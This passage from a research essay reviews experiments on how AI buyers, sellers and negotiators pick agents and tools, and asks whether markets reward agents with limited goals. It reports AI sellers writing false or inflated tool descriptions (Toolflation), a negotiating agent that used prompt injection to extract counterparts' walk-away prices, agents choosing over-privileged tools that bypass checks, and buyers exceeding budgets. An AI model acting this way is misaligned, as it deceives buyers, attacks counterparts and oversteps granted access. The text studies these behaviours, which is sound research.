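When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers also fell, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. So a purchasing agent seems less likely to compare the permissions and past incidents of fifty candidates, although newer models may do better.

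In the same experiment, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when they received only the three best matches. They could ask about an amenity and act on the answer because the customer had requested it. This gives some reason to hope that an AI buyer could do the same with bookkeeping agents if it had a short list and a brief that mentions limits.

### Which parts of a tool's listing matter

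Choosing a tool is closer to choosing an agent, because the buyer reads a machine-readable listing and usually can't see the software behind it. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein and colleagues showed that when several tools do the same thing, their position and metadata (names, descriptions and similar details) can determine which one is chosen. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) worked out which details matter most by changing one at a time.

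The researchers gave five models five kinds of task, such as sending an email or checking the weather, with 50 requests for each. The candidate tools differed only in the server's name, the tool's name, its description or its parameter schema, which lists the inputs it accepts. They balanced the order of the tools so that position could not explain the results.

The schema had the largest and most consistent effect. When models chose between two email tools, renaming one tool's "to" field to "recipient_id" cut that tool's share of choices to between 1% and 10%. Renaming the field to "receiver" left the tool with 35% to 51%. The models may have taken "recipient_id" to mean an internal code, whereas the request gave an email address. Models also tended to choose a tool more often when its description explained its inputs or results.

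This is a preference for presentation, since every tool could do the job. But the models apparently used the presentation to judge whether a tool fitted the request. When a request included someone to copy in and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool, even when it was listed second.

A limit might therefore influence a purchasing agent more as a schema field than as a sentence. A bookkeeping agent's schema could include fields for a spending cap or the name of the person who must approve extra work. A purchasing agent whose brief gave a cap would then have a reason to prefer an agent that accepts one. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the field could also deter a purchasing agent if it made the job seem to require information the purchasing agent didn't have.

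### Toolflation

The researchers controlled the listings in all these tool experiments. In a real market, sellers write their own and may use AI agents to do it. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google and the University of Toronto, tested what happens when they do.

The researchers took ten real data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram from an online store. For each platform they wrote 360 questions, such as a product's bestseller rank or an account's number of followers. Before the market opened, they ran every tool on every product or account, so they knew which tools could answer which questions. The best Amazon tool could answer 92% of the Amazon questions, and four of the ten could answer none. A buyer choosing at random would succeed 28% of the time on Amazon, and a perfect buyer 98%.

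Each tool had an AI seller, which saw the inputs the tool accepted and one real example of its output. The seller also saw all ten current descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the previous round. Its instructions were to get chosen more often, with no mention of honesty. Before each of nineteen rounds, it could rewrite its description in up to 300 characters.

The buyers were two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. For each question, they read the ten descriptions in random order and picked a tool. The researchers hid the vendors' names and the number of past users, and told the agents that all the tools cost the same. This isolated the effect of the descriptions, but it also removed information that might protect a buyer in a real market.

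Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash took turns as the sellers. Tang and colleagues tested the sellers' honesty by comparing each claim with the example output the seller had seen. They tested accuracy by comparing the claim with what the tool returned across all thirty products or accounts.

With every model, the descriptions ended up promising more than the vendors' originals, including data that the tool usually failed to return. Gemini 3.8 Flash's final Amazon descriptions averaged 4.7 claims each that the seller's own example contradicted. The other four models averaged at most 0.8, close to the level in the original Amazon descriptions.

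Gemini's sellers also copied the most popular listings until the tools became hard to tell apart. The buyers then took whichever tool came first for 61% to 79% of questions. Their success fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, which is little better than chance, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

Under the other four models, buyers' success never ended more than 7 points below its starting level, and in 11 of the 16 markets it ended higher. Sellers that name the data their tools return can help buyers match tools to questions, even if the sellers exaggerate a little.

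Buyers chose one tool for its description, although it could answer none of the questions. The tool was a database of contact details for Amazon sellers, and no buyer chose it while its description was accurate. In the fourth round, its Gemini seller began to present it as a tool for product data, and it went on to win up to 53 choices a round. Twice the seller went back to describing a contact database, and both times buyers stopped choosing the tool until the seller copied the product tools' descriptions again.

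The best tool could lose market share even when buyers did well. With DeepSeek's sellers, the best tool's share of Amazon choices fell from about 63% to 21% as other capable tools replaced it. With GPT-5.6 Sol's sellers, it ended with 90% of Claude Code's choices but 8% of Codex's. So a desirable trait can lose most of its market share without any buyer being harmed enough to notice.

### Claims that anyone can make

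The economic theory of cheap talk helps explain the collapse. If a claim costs nothing to make, buyers can't check it, and every seller gains by making it, then buyers learn nothing from it. "Asks before going beyond its assigned work" fits this description. If that claim began to attract orders, the developer of the $38 bookkeeping agent could add it to its listing the same day.

False claims about a tool's limits would also go undetected longer than false claims about its data, because a missing follower count is obvious as soon as the tool runs, while harmful overreach is rare.

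Sellers' instructions made a large difference for Gemini. In shorter reruns on Amazon, Tang and colleagues told Gemini's sellers to describe only what their tools return. Buyers' success averaged 94% in the later rounds, compared with 41% under the original instructions. When the sellers were told instead that their revenue depended entirely on being chosen, success averaged 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol's sellers behaved much the same under all three instructions. The vendor writes the seller's instructions, so a buyer can't rely on the seller having been told to be honest.

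Tang and colleagues propose that platforms publish, next to each tool's description, records of what the tool returns. A similar record could show how often an agent acted outside its task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that an agent's reputation include a safety score for keeping to set protocols. Whoever delegates a task would then decide how good a reputation the task requires. An owner might accept a middling score for sorting receipts but demand a high one for making payments.

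An agent can improve such a reputation score by taking only simple, low-risk jobs. A bookkeeping agent that turned away firms with untidy accounts would have fewer chances to overstep, so its record would make it look better behaved than it is.

### Orchestrators choosing models

An orchestrator may know the other models' names, and can then respond to those as well. In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let each of eleven models from seven vendors pass parts of its work to the others. They compared how often a model chose one from its own vendor with how often it would have done so by chance. For example, if a vendor supplied three of the eleven models, two of the ten possible partners for each would be from its own vendor, so it would choose one of them 20% of the time by chance.

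GPT-5.5 chose its own vendor's models 3.65 times as often as chance, though on only 52 delegations. Anthropic's models were neutral, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose its own vendor's models only 0.70 times as often as chance. Some orchestrators may therefore strongly favour their own vendor, but not all do. In *Diagon*, agents that could see model families also came to prefer their own family. The vendor's name is a fact about the seller, but it indicates boundedness only if the vendor builds similar limits into all its models.

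Gao and colleagues also tested what information helps an orchestrator choose well. They used earlier results to rank the models on each skill, then counted how often an orchestrator picked the best model for the task. It did so 14.2% of the time when it had only the models' names, and 29.5% of the time when it could look up measured results for each model as needed.

Putting the same measurements in the orchestrator's instructions from the start gave 20.8%. Profiles drawn from vendors' claims and public leaderboards, also supplied from the start, gave 7.5%, which was worse than names alone. These percentages are rough because each comes from 122 to 339 delegations. They still suggest that a record of an agent's limits should contain measurements, and that buyers may use the record better if they can look it up when they choose.

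The better choices made no detectable difference to the finished work, partly because the models rarely delegated. Even on the tasks that prompted the most delegation, they averaged at most 0.41 delegations per task. An owner would not have known from the results alone whether the orchestrator was choosing well.

### Choosing partners by personality

Orchestrators may also respond to how another agent describes its character. Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Birds of a Feather*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to choose one of six partners for tasks such as planning or generating ideas. They told it that the six differed only in personality, not in ability, speed or cost. Each had a two-sentence description with one strength and one drawback.

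In 150 trials, the model chose the conscientious partner 69% of the time, the open-minded one 22% and the anxious one 9%. It never chose the extraverted, agreeable or balanced partner. The choice depended largely on the task, and the model chose the open-minded partner for every creative task. In a second set of trials, the choosing model had its own personality, and it picked partners like itself less often than chance would predict.

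The conscientious partner's description said it "reliably finishes what it starts" and could be slow to depart from a plan. The model chose the anxious partner for 37% of the analytical tasks, usually because it seemed likely to double-check for mistakes. Both results suggest that an AI selector can favor a partner described as cautious when caution looks useful for the task.

But they are weak evidence about boundedness, because a conscientious agent could follow a plan that never ends. The experiment also used a single model and charged nothing extra for caution, whereas a real buyer may have to pay $2 more per job for it.

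### Choosing tools with less power

The experiments closest to testing a choice based on limits vary how much power a tool has. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 scenarios in which an agent could use any of six tools. Three had modest permissions and three had more power than the job needed. For instance, to change an employee's manager, the agent could submit a standard personnel form or write directly to the company's database, bypassing the usual checks. All six tools could do the job, but the modest ones sometimes returned a temporary error.

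In more than 30% of scenarios, six of the eleven models chose a powerful tool without first trying a modest one. The rate was 65% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. General safety training did not reliably help. It made another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, much less willing to carry out harmful requests, but the model also chose needlessly powerful tools more often, with the rate rising from 50% to 61%.

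Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the scenarios on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* When nothing failed, two small Qwen models used a powerful tool only 6% to 8% of the time. When each modest tool failed on its first use, they turned to a powerful one too early in 57% to 63% of scenarios. These models apparently favored modest tools until doing so took some effort.

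The researchers then added a label to each tool with its level of access and a "privilege cost" from 1 to 10. In some runs they also told the model to use the least powerful tool that would do the job and to retry before moving to a stronger one. Qwen3.5-397B, a large model, gave these results:

| What the model received | Turned to a powerful tool too early | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|
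| Neither | 38% | 19% |
| Labels | 19% | 22% |
| Instruction | 10% | 40% |
| Labels and instruction | 3% | 51% |

Labels alone mostly changed the order in which the model tried tools. In one scenario, it used each modest tool once, got three temporary errors and then moved to a powerful tool. When it also had the instruction, it retried the first modest tool, which worked.

The content of the privilege labels mattered, since a label in the same format that gave a tool's response time instead did not reduce early use of powerful tools in any of the eight models. The labels' accuracy mattered less. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the values on the labels with random numbers, the two small models still responded almost as strongly. Labels are therefore robust to honest mistakes, but a dishonest seller could also benefit from a false one.

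A tool's permissions, like a spending limit, don't determine an agent's goals. But these results suggest that AI selectors will respond to clear information about limits, and will respond more when their principal has asked for restraint.

### How much weight a limit would need

A limit affects an AI buyer's choice only if it appears in what the buyer reads, the buyer believes it, and the buyer gives it enough weight against everything else. A seller can easily include the limit in what the buyer reads, but whether the buyer believes it depends on records or testers that the seller can't control.

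Allouah and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of the third. With Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge let a seller raise its price by 92% without losing customers. If an AI buyer gave a platform's badge for boundedness a tenth as much weight in its scoring, the agent that earned it could charge about 7% more. The $40 bookkeeping agent costs 5% more than its rival, so the badge would make up for its higher price, but perhaps not for its worse punctuality as well.

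That is an optimistic comparison, because "Overall Pick" suggests a product is the best choice in general. A badge for boundedness might not matter to a buyer whose brief mentions only price and reliability. Worse, the buyer could take it as a sign that the agent does less for the money.

### An experiment that would measure it

There seems to be no published experiment in which AI buyers chose between agents that differed in their autonomy or limits. One would be fairly simple to run. An AI buyer could receive a firm's brief and choose between two bookkeeping agents, over and over, while the researchers varied the following independently:

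- The price, from $36 to $42 a job.
- The share of jobs finished on time, from 93% to 99%.
- The limits in the listing. One version would say that the agent asks before going beyond its assigned work, another that it keeps looking for savings after the books are done. A third would have a neutral sentence of the same length.
- The source of that statement, either the developer or an independent tester with records of past jobs.
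- The brief, which would either mention limits or leave them out.

The order of the two agents would be random. Each attribute must vary separately, because in the example so far the agent that asks is also more expensive and slower. A purchasing agent that rejects it may be responding only to its price or speed.

A conditional logit would then estimate from the choices how much more the buyer would pay for an agent that promises to ask. If each 1% rise in price lowers an agent's score by 0.016, roughly as it did for Claude Sonnet 4, and the promise raises the score by 0.08, the buyer would pay about 5% more, or about $2 on a $38 job.

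The experiment could also check whether that premium is sensible. In some runs, the listings would show that only the agent without the limit makes $2,000 mistakes, either once in 500 jobs or once in 1,000. A good buyer should pay about half as much for the limit at the lower rate, while a buyer that merely likes cautious wording would pay the same at either rate.

About 800 choices between otherwise equal agents would usually be enough to detect a 55% preference for one of them. In *Toolflation*, a buyer's choice cost a little over 3 cents on average, so 800 would cost less than $30. Testing more models and conditions would cost more, but cost isn't what prevents these tests.

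People should face the same choices, since the argument from human selection depends on how AI buyers compare with them. If AI buyers pay for limits only when the brief mentions them, owners can fix the problem by writing better briefs. If they ignore limits even then, the listings or the models have to change. If AI buyers prefer the agent that keeps looking for savings when price and punctuality are equal, they favour open-ended agents directly, and the forecast no longer needs to rely on a link between open-endedness and low prices or high performance.

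## What AI counterparties reward in negotiation

A supplier's sales agent can give one purchasing agent a better price than another, or refuse to deal with an agent. Owners tend to keep purchasing agents that bring back good terms and replace those that don't, so the sales agent can influence which ones they keep.

An agent that bargains hard may get more out of each deal but find fewer partners willing to make one, so counterparties' concessions and refusals can favour different traits. Several experiments have measured this trade-off between AI agents. None of them varied whether an agent's goal had a limit, so they support only inferences about boundedness.

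### Why an owner might send an aggressive agent

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by handing the decision to someone with different aims. A threat becomes believable when the person in charge of it would carry it out. Instructions can have the same effect. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* explains that an agent with irreversible orders to play a certain strategy commits its principal to that strategy. Vickers (1985) and Fershtman and Judd (1987) applied the idea to firms, whose owners can reward managers for output or sales as well as profit.

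Suppose two firms make the same product, and each has an AI agent that decides how much to produce. If neither made any, a customer would pay $12 more than a unit costs to make. Each unit that either firm makes lowers this margin by $1, so if the firms make *q*₁ and *q*₂ units:

profit of firm 1 = *q*₁ × (12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂)

An agent whose only goal is profit does best by making (12 − the rival's output) ÷ 2 units. If both agents do this, each makes 4 units, the margin is $4, and each firm earns $16.

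Now suppose firm 1's owner tells its agent to act as though every unit earned $3 more than it does. The agent then makes (15 − the rival's output) ÷ 2 units. Firm 2's agent expects this and cuts back, because keeping its output up would lower its own profit. Firm 1 makes 6 units and firm 2 makes 3, at a margin of $3 per unit, so they earn $18 and $9. Firm 1's agent earns more for its owner by overvaluing each unit than it would by aiming at profit directly.

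Firm 2's owner can do the same. If each owner picks the best imaginary bonus given the other's choice, both choose $2.40 a unit. Each agent then makes 4.8 units, the margin falls to $2.40, and each firm earns $11.52. Both owners would earn more if both went back to their original agents, but an owner who went back alone would earn only $10.24. Customers benefit because they get more of the product at a lower price.

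Selection could produce the same result even if no owner knows the theory. One owner tries an aggressive agent, sees profit rise from $16 to $18, and keeps the agent. The other owner sees profit fall to $9, tries an aggressive agent too, and recovers to about $10.

Hadfield and Koh note that a firm can shape a human negotiator's preferences only within practical limits, but could in principle choose an AI agent's preferences quite flexibly. But people don't always want a ruthless delegate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which people bargained more fairly when acting through a programmed agent, though it also cites work in which delegation led to more selfish behaviour and even cheating.

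### When a softer agent does better

Firms that compete on price can gain from using a less aggressive agent. Sklivas (1987) found in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* that when owners choose their managers' incentives, firms competing on quantity behave more competitively, while firms competing on price behave more like a cartel.

To see why, suppose two firms share 24 customers. At equal prices each gets 12, and every $1 difference in price moves one customer to the cheaper firm. With prices measured in dollars above cost, a profit-seeking agent does best by charging (12 + the rival's price) ÷ 2. If both agents seek profit, each charges $12 above cost and earns $144.

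If one owner tells its agent to act as though each sale cost $9 more than it does, the agent charges $18. The rival's agent can then raise its price to $15. If both owners choose their agents' instructions this way, both prices reach $24. The table compares the two markets.

| Who changes their agent's aims | Profits when firms compete on quantity | Profits when firms compete on price |
|---|---|---|
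| Neither owner | $16 each | $144 each |
| One owner | $18, and $9 for the rival | $162, and $225 for the rival |
| Both owners | $11.52 each | $288 each |

Which agent people select also depends on how they compare agents. In the price market, an owner who compares profit before and after adopting the softer agent will keep it, because profit rose from $144 to $162. A developer that copies whichever agent earned most will copy the rival's profit-seeking agent, which earned $225. The simulated market in *Diagon* likewise copied its richest agent.

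### What the other side can see

The aggressive agent in the quantity market earned more only because its rival expected it to be aggressive. If firm 2's agent doesn't know about the $3 bonus, it keeps making 4 units. Firm 1's agent then makes 5.5, the margin drops to $2.50, and firm 1 earns $13.75 instead of $16.

Katz (1991) showed in *Game-Playing Agents* that a secret contract between an owner and an agent can't commit the owner to a strategy if everyone knows both that some contract solves the usual problems of motivating an agent and that the owner and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. When these conditions fail, a secret contract may commit the owner.

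Counterparties may find an AI agent's aims especially hard to observe, because its owner can change them by editing a private prompt. But AI agents could also be more transparent than people. Hadfield and Koh describe theoretical work in which agents read each other's source code before they act. This lets them cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, because each program can cooperate on the condition that the other will too. Checking the other agent's code would be easier with short programs than with large language models, whose behavior is hard to predict from their parameters.

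Over many rounds of selection, visibility also affects which aims survive. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) models individuals who meet at random and play a game, and whose preferences may differ from the payoffs that determine their success. A stable outcome must be efficient if the players can see each other's preferences, but if they can't, each player in a stable outcome is doing the best it can for itself given what the other does.

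This result differs from the one in the quantity market, where both firms earned less when their agents' aims were visible. The results probably differ because owners in that market could choose only how highly their agents valued output, whereas Dekel and colleagues allowed a much wider range of preferences.

### Aggressive agents with limited goals

An aggressive agent needn't have an open-ended goal. If a purchasing agent is told to hire a bookkeeping agent for $38 a job or walk away, it can refuse every higher offer and then stop as soon as it gets its price. A sales agent that gives in on every price might have an open-ended goal, because its owner might have told it to win as many contracts as possible.

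Strategic delegation is therefore a reason to expect tougher agents in some markets, but not agents that never stop. It could favour open-ended agents indirectly if owners make their agents tough in the easiest way. Telling an agent to "get the lowest price you can" is easier than choosing a good walk-away price, but it sets no point at which the agent has done enough.

### When agents can refuse a partner

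The two firms in these examples can only deal with each other. In many markets an agent can look for another partner, so a reputation for squeezing partners drives business away.

An early computer study, *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that letting players choose and refuse partners could significantly change which behaviour evolved. It left open how much the effect depended on details of the simulation. The economist Robert Frank had argued in 1987 that evolution can favour those who can commit themselves, provided others can recognise them.

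Wang and Wu (2023) develop this into a general model in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*. Agents pair up and agree on how to play a game. A set of pairs is stable if no two agents would both gain by leaving their partners for each other. The payoffs then determine which preferences spread.

Purely selfish agents are hard to exploit, but they can get stuck in arrangements that waste value for both sides. Agents that care only about the joint payoff avoid this waste, but may accept a tiny share of that payoff. Wang and Wu find two types of agent that avoid both problems when all agents can see each other's types. One type insists first on the largest joint payoff and then bargains for its own share. The other cares only about getting the largest joint payoff in deals with its own type.

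The first kind is fairly close to what an owner would want from a purchasing agent, but it can lose its advantage when types are hidden. An agent with a bad partner may hesitate to leave, because the next partner could be a different type that plays the agreement differently. Agents that care only about their own kind don't face this problem, since they lose nothing by leaving a partner of another type.

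The evidence on whether AI agents favour their own kind is mixed. Agents in *Diagon* came to prefer their own model family, while those in the personality experiment by Wang and colleagues tended to avoid partners like themselves. Neither result tests the theory directly, because an agent's model family or described personality doesn't show how it will split the gains from a deal.

Partner choice rewards reliable agents only if others can recognise them, and current models seem bad at recognising them. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tested how models rely on imperfect partners. The models often overreacted to evidence and bought too much protection, paid for checks that could not be expected to improve their decisions, or ignored what ordinary cooperation had already revealed. A reliable agent might therefore get less credit than it deserves. But a counterparty that overpays for protection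 might also overpay for proof of an agent's limits.

### Limits as commitments

A spending limit can strengthen a purchasing agent's position if the other side can verify it. Suppose a developer could profitably supply bookkeeping at $36 a job, and a firm would pay up to $42 if it had to. A sales agent with this information will hold out for close to $42. But if the purchasing agent can prove, perhaps with a signed mandate, that its owner has authorised no more than $38, the sales agent must accept $38 or lose the sale.

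The cap has to be in the right range. A cap of $35 prevents a deal that could have benefited both sides, and a cap of $50 only shows the seller how much it can ask for.

Besides a limit on spending, a limit on the agent's goal can be valuable when the other side has to pay a cost before it sees any benefit. Suppose it costs the developer $600 to set up a new client and $35 to do each job. If a firm's purchasing agent stops looking once it has found a supplier, and the firm buys 20 jobs a month for a year at $38, the developer covers the set-up cost and makes $120. A purchasing agent that never stops looking for savings might switch to a rival after three months, and the developer would have to charge $45 per job to break even on those 60 jobs. A developer that could tell the two agents apart would have reason to offer $38 only to the one that stops looking.

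This is probably the best reason to think that counterparties could favour bounded agents, but a contract can give the developer the same protection. If the firm leaves after three months at $38 a job, the developer is $420 short. An exit fee of $420 would cover this loss whatever the purchasing agent wanted, so the developer could offer the low price to an open-ended agent too.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, studied whether AI agents can write contracts that commit them to cooperate. They argue that promises between AI agents may be worth little, because anyone can start an agent and shut it down before it earns a lasting reputation. They had pairs of agents play a board game in which a player gives up a chip of a square's colour to enter that square. Each player started with 14 chips of one colour and none of the other,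 so on many boards it needed its partner's help. Reaching the goal earned 20 points, and each leftover chip earned 5.

In one version, an agent could promise chips in return for its partner's later moves and then break the promise. Other versions let the agents negotiate a contract before play began. Under one type of contract, software transferred the promised chip as soon as the partner reached the agreed square, and a player that couldn't supply the chip scored zero. Another type let a player promise some of the points it would earn for reaching the goal. This type was meant for boards where one player could reach the goal alone and had little reason to help the other.

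Contracts could improve joint results more than ordinary trading did. But each model played only against a copy of itself, so the experiment doesn't show how well contracts protect an agent from a different or more capable model.

If such contracts become cheap and reliable, counterparties will care less about each other's goals. Limits on goals would still matter for conduct that nobody thought to address in the contract, such as a bookkeeping agent using a supplier's confidential prices to find savings elsewhere.

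### Warm and dominant agents in a competition

The largest experiment on negotiation between AI agents was a competition. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their instructions. Every agent negotiated with every other, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. In one scenario, the agents haggled over the price of a chair. In the others, they played a landlord and a tenant or a recruiter and a job candidate, and both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues.

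Another AI model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertive and competitive tactics. Warm agents reached deals more often, which gave them more points overall in the negotiations with several issues, although they got less from each deal than colder agents did. Dominant agents got more from each deal but created less value for the two sides together.

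The agent that claimed the most value for itself cheated by using prompt injection, placing commands in its messages that made other agents reveal what they would accept. When a counterpart offered worse terms than it had revealed it would accept, the agent asked "how am I supposed to do that?" until the counterpart improved the offer. Its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 4% of all agents.

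The competition counted those ratings, so they lowered the agent's rank. The agent lost no business over them, because the study looked only at single encounters. An owner who judged agents by money alone would have kept it. In a market where counterparties could see its ratings and refuse to deal with it, the agent might have run out of partners.

The agent with the best combined results did well on almost every measure. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for its counterparts' ratings. Its instructions were to prepare thoroughly by setting priorities, working out what the other side wanted, and fixing a price at which it would walk away. They also included safeguards to stop other agents from extracting its plans. This agent's results show that an agent can have firm limits and still bargain well, although a walk-away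 price limits which deals an agent accepts, not what it pursues.

### Stronger models and better prices

Models also differ in how well they bargain. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had one of five budgets, from 20% below wholesale to 20% above retail, and was told to get the lowest price it could within that budget. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself. All nine models are now old, but the pattern is informative.

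OpenAI's o3 won the largest discounts as a buyer and conceded the least as a seller, but it closed relatively few deals. GPT-4.1 made the most total profit, 13.3 times that of GPT-3.5, the weakest seller. GPT-4o-mini made the most on each sale but also closed few deals, while GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models closed many at thin margins. An owner who selected agents by profit per sale would therefore keep GPT-4o-mini, even though GPT-4.1 made more in total.

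The choice of model mattered more for sellers than for buyers. Against a GPT-3.5 seller, the best and worst buyers' discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points. Against a GPT-3.5 buyer, sellers' discounts varied by 14.9 points. Zhu and colleagues also compared deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong negotiator, with deals in which a weaker model replaced one copy. Weaker sellers took about 9.5% less on average, and weaker buyers paid roughly 2% more. Negotiation may therefore put more selection pressure on sales agents than on purchasing agents.

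Two of the failures are closer to boundedness. Buyers with generous budgets tended to accept the first price below their budget, and their average discount was almost 9 points smaller than that of buyers with the tightest budgets. They treated any price below the budget as good enough, although their owners had asked for the lowest price. Other buyers kept demanding reductions until they ran out of rounds, even after the seller had named its final price. This happened most with weak models on low budgets.

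Stopping too early and failing to stop both hurt the owner, so these results don't clearly favour bounded or open-ended agents. An owner could reduce both problems by giving the agent a target price and a time to give up, as well as a budget.

A stated budget didn't always hold, either. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded it in about 12% of cases, and GPT-3.5 in about 6%.

### Whether people notice a worse deal

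If owners can't tell that another agent would have done better, they have no reason to switch. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 of the company's employees and their own belongings. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each person's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and agreed on sales for a week without consulting anyone. In the market where people exchanged the goods afterwards, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

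Anthropic ran four versions of the market in total. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, a small one. Anthropic could then compare how the two agents did for the same person, or even with the same object. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

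On average, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals. Across items that sold more than once, Opus agents got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers. These differences are large in a market where the median price was $12.

People barely noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. People were ranking whole bundles of goods, so some may have preferred Haiku's results because it bought things they liked better.

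Aggressive instructions didn't help either. Sellers who asked their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the instructions had no statistically significant effect on selling prices. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions didn't pay less.

This seems to conflict with the competition, where instructions made a large difference. The entrants had five days to test and refine their instructions for the final round, whereas the employees described what they wanted in an interview of less than ten minutes. *Project Deal* was also far smaller, so it could have missed a modest effect. The results suggest that carefully designed tactics can have a large effect, even though a casual request to be tough has little.

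In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment on negotiations among several parties, people tended to choose an AI adviser over an agent that negotiated for them, even though full delegation might have earned them more. They may have wanted to keep control of the bargaining, or they may not have known how good the agent was. By contrast, 46% of participants in *Project Deal* said they would pay for an agent like theirs, but they were Anthropic employees who had volunteered to let AI trade for them.

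Comparing an agent's results with what an ideal negotiator could have achieved is a better way for a business to catch a weak negotiator than asking whether people feel satisfied. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) does this for bargaining between firms in a supply chain, using a game whose best strategies economists have worked out. The comparison can distinguish an agent that gives too much to the other side from one that wastes value for both, for example by delaying a deal. This comparison matters most in procurement, where a firm may send the same agent to hundreds of suppliers too small to be worth a human negotiator's time, and the agent can repeat the same mistake with each of them.

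## How selection for price and performance can change boundedness

An owner who keeps whichever agent gets the best terms also keeps that agent's other traits, including ones the owner never considered. Traits are correlated if they tend to occur together, so selecting for one also makes the other more common. The forecast that agents will drift towards open-ended goals depends on such a correlation. Its fourth premise is that whatever AI selectors reward tends to be correlated with open-endedness. If it is correlated with boundedness instead, agents could become more bounded even if no buyer cares about limits.

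### Selection on several traits at once

The Price equation gives the total effect of selection on boundedness but doesn't separate its causes. Biologists do that with an equation they credit to Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*:

Δz̄ = Gβ

- Δz̄ lists the change in the average of each trait over one round of selection. For AI agents, a round might be a year of renewals and new releases.
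- G is a table of variances and covariances. A variance measures how much agents differ in one trait, and a covariance measures how far two traits rise and fall together. Both count only differences that new versions inherit. A bookkeeping agent's prompt counts, but its luck in getting a client with tidy accounts does not.
- β lists the strength of selection on each trait, meaning how much an agent's relative success rises with each extra unit of that trait when its other traits stay the same.

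With only performance and boundedness in the table, the line for boundedness reads:

change in boundedness = (variance of boundedness × selection on boundedness) + (covariance × selection on performance)

In *Floral signals*, a study of how pollinators shape flowers, the corresponding terms are the direct and indirect components of the response to selection. A trait that nobody rewards can still change through the indirect component, even though its direct component is zero.

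Suppose we measure both traits in standard deviations, so that each has a variance of 1. Buyers select on performance with a strength of 0.4, which means that an agent one standard deviation better than average leaves 40% more copies than the average agent. They put no weight on boundedness. Suppose also that better performers tend to be less bounded, with a covariance of −0.5. Then in each round:

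change in performance = (1 × 0.4) + (−0.5 × 0) = 0.4

change in boundedness = (1 × 0) + (−0.5 × 0.4) = −0.2

If nothing else changed for ten rounds, average boundedness would fall by two standard deviations. If boundedness among the original agents followed a bell curve, the average agent would then be less bounded than about 98% of them.

A direct weight of 0.2 on boundedness would hold it steady, because 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, but performance would then rise by 0.3 a round instead of 0.4. With a covariance of +0.5, boundedness would rise by 0.2 a round without any direct weight on it.

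Buyers also care about price, and selecting for cheaper agents may increase boundedness. Suppose boundedness has a covariance of −0.5 with performance but +0.5 with cheapness, because an agent that stops uses less computing time. If buyers put a weight of 0.4 on performance and 0.2 on cheapness, boundedness falls by 0.1 per round. If they raise the weight on cheapness to 0.6, it rises by 0.1. Boundedness could therefore rise in one market and fall in another, even if both sell the same agents.

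Lande and Arnold's equation holds only under simplifying conditions, as Watanabe (2023) notes in *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures*. One is that heritable values follow a bell curve, according to *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*. Boundedness may not follow one, because a prompt either contains a stopping rule or doesn't. The bell-curve condition matters less for software than for flowers, because if copies inherit every trait exactly, the equation for a single round is the Price equation with its covariance split up by source.

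A bigger difficulty is that developers can change G. A plant breeder may have to work with genes that affect two traits together, whereas a developer can add a stopping rule to its best-selling agent in an afternoon. If the rule doesn't reduce performance, the link between performance and boundedness weakens. But a developer has little reason to add such a rule if its customers don't reward limits.

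### A simulated market that charged for effort

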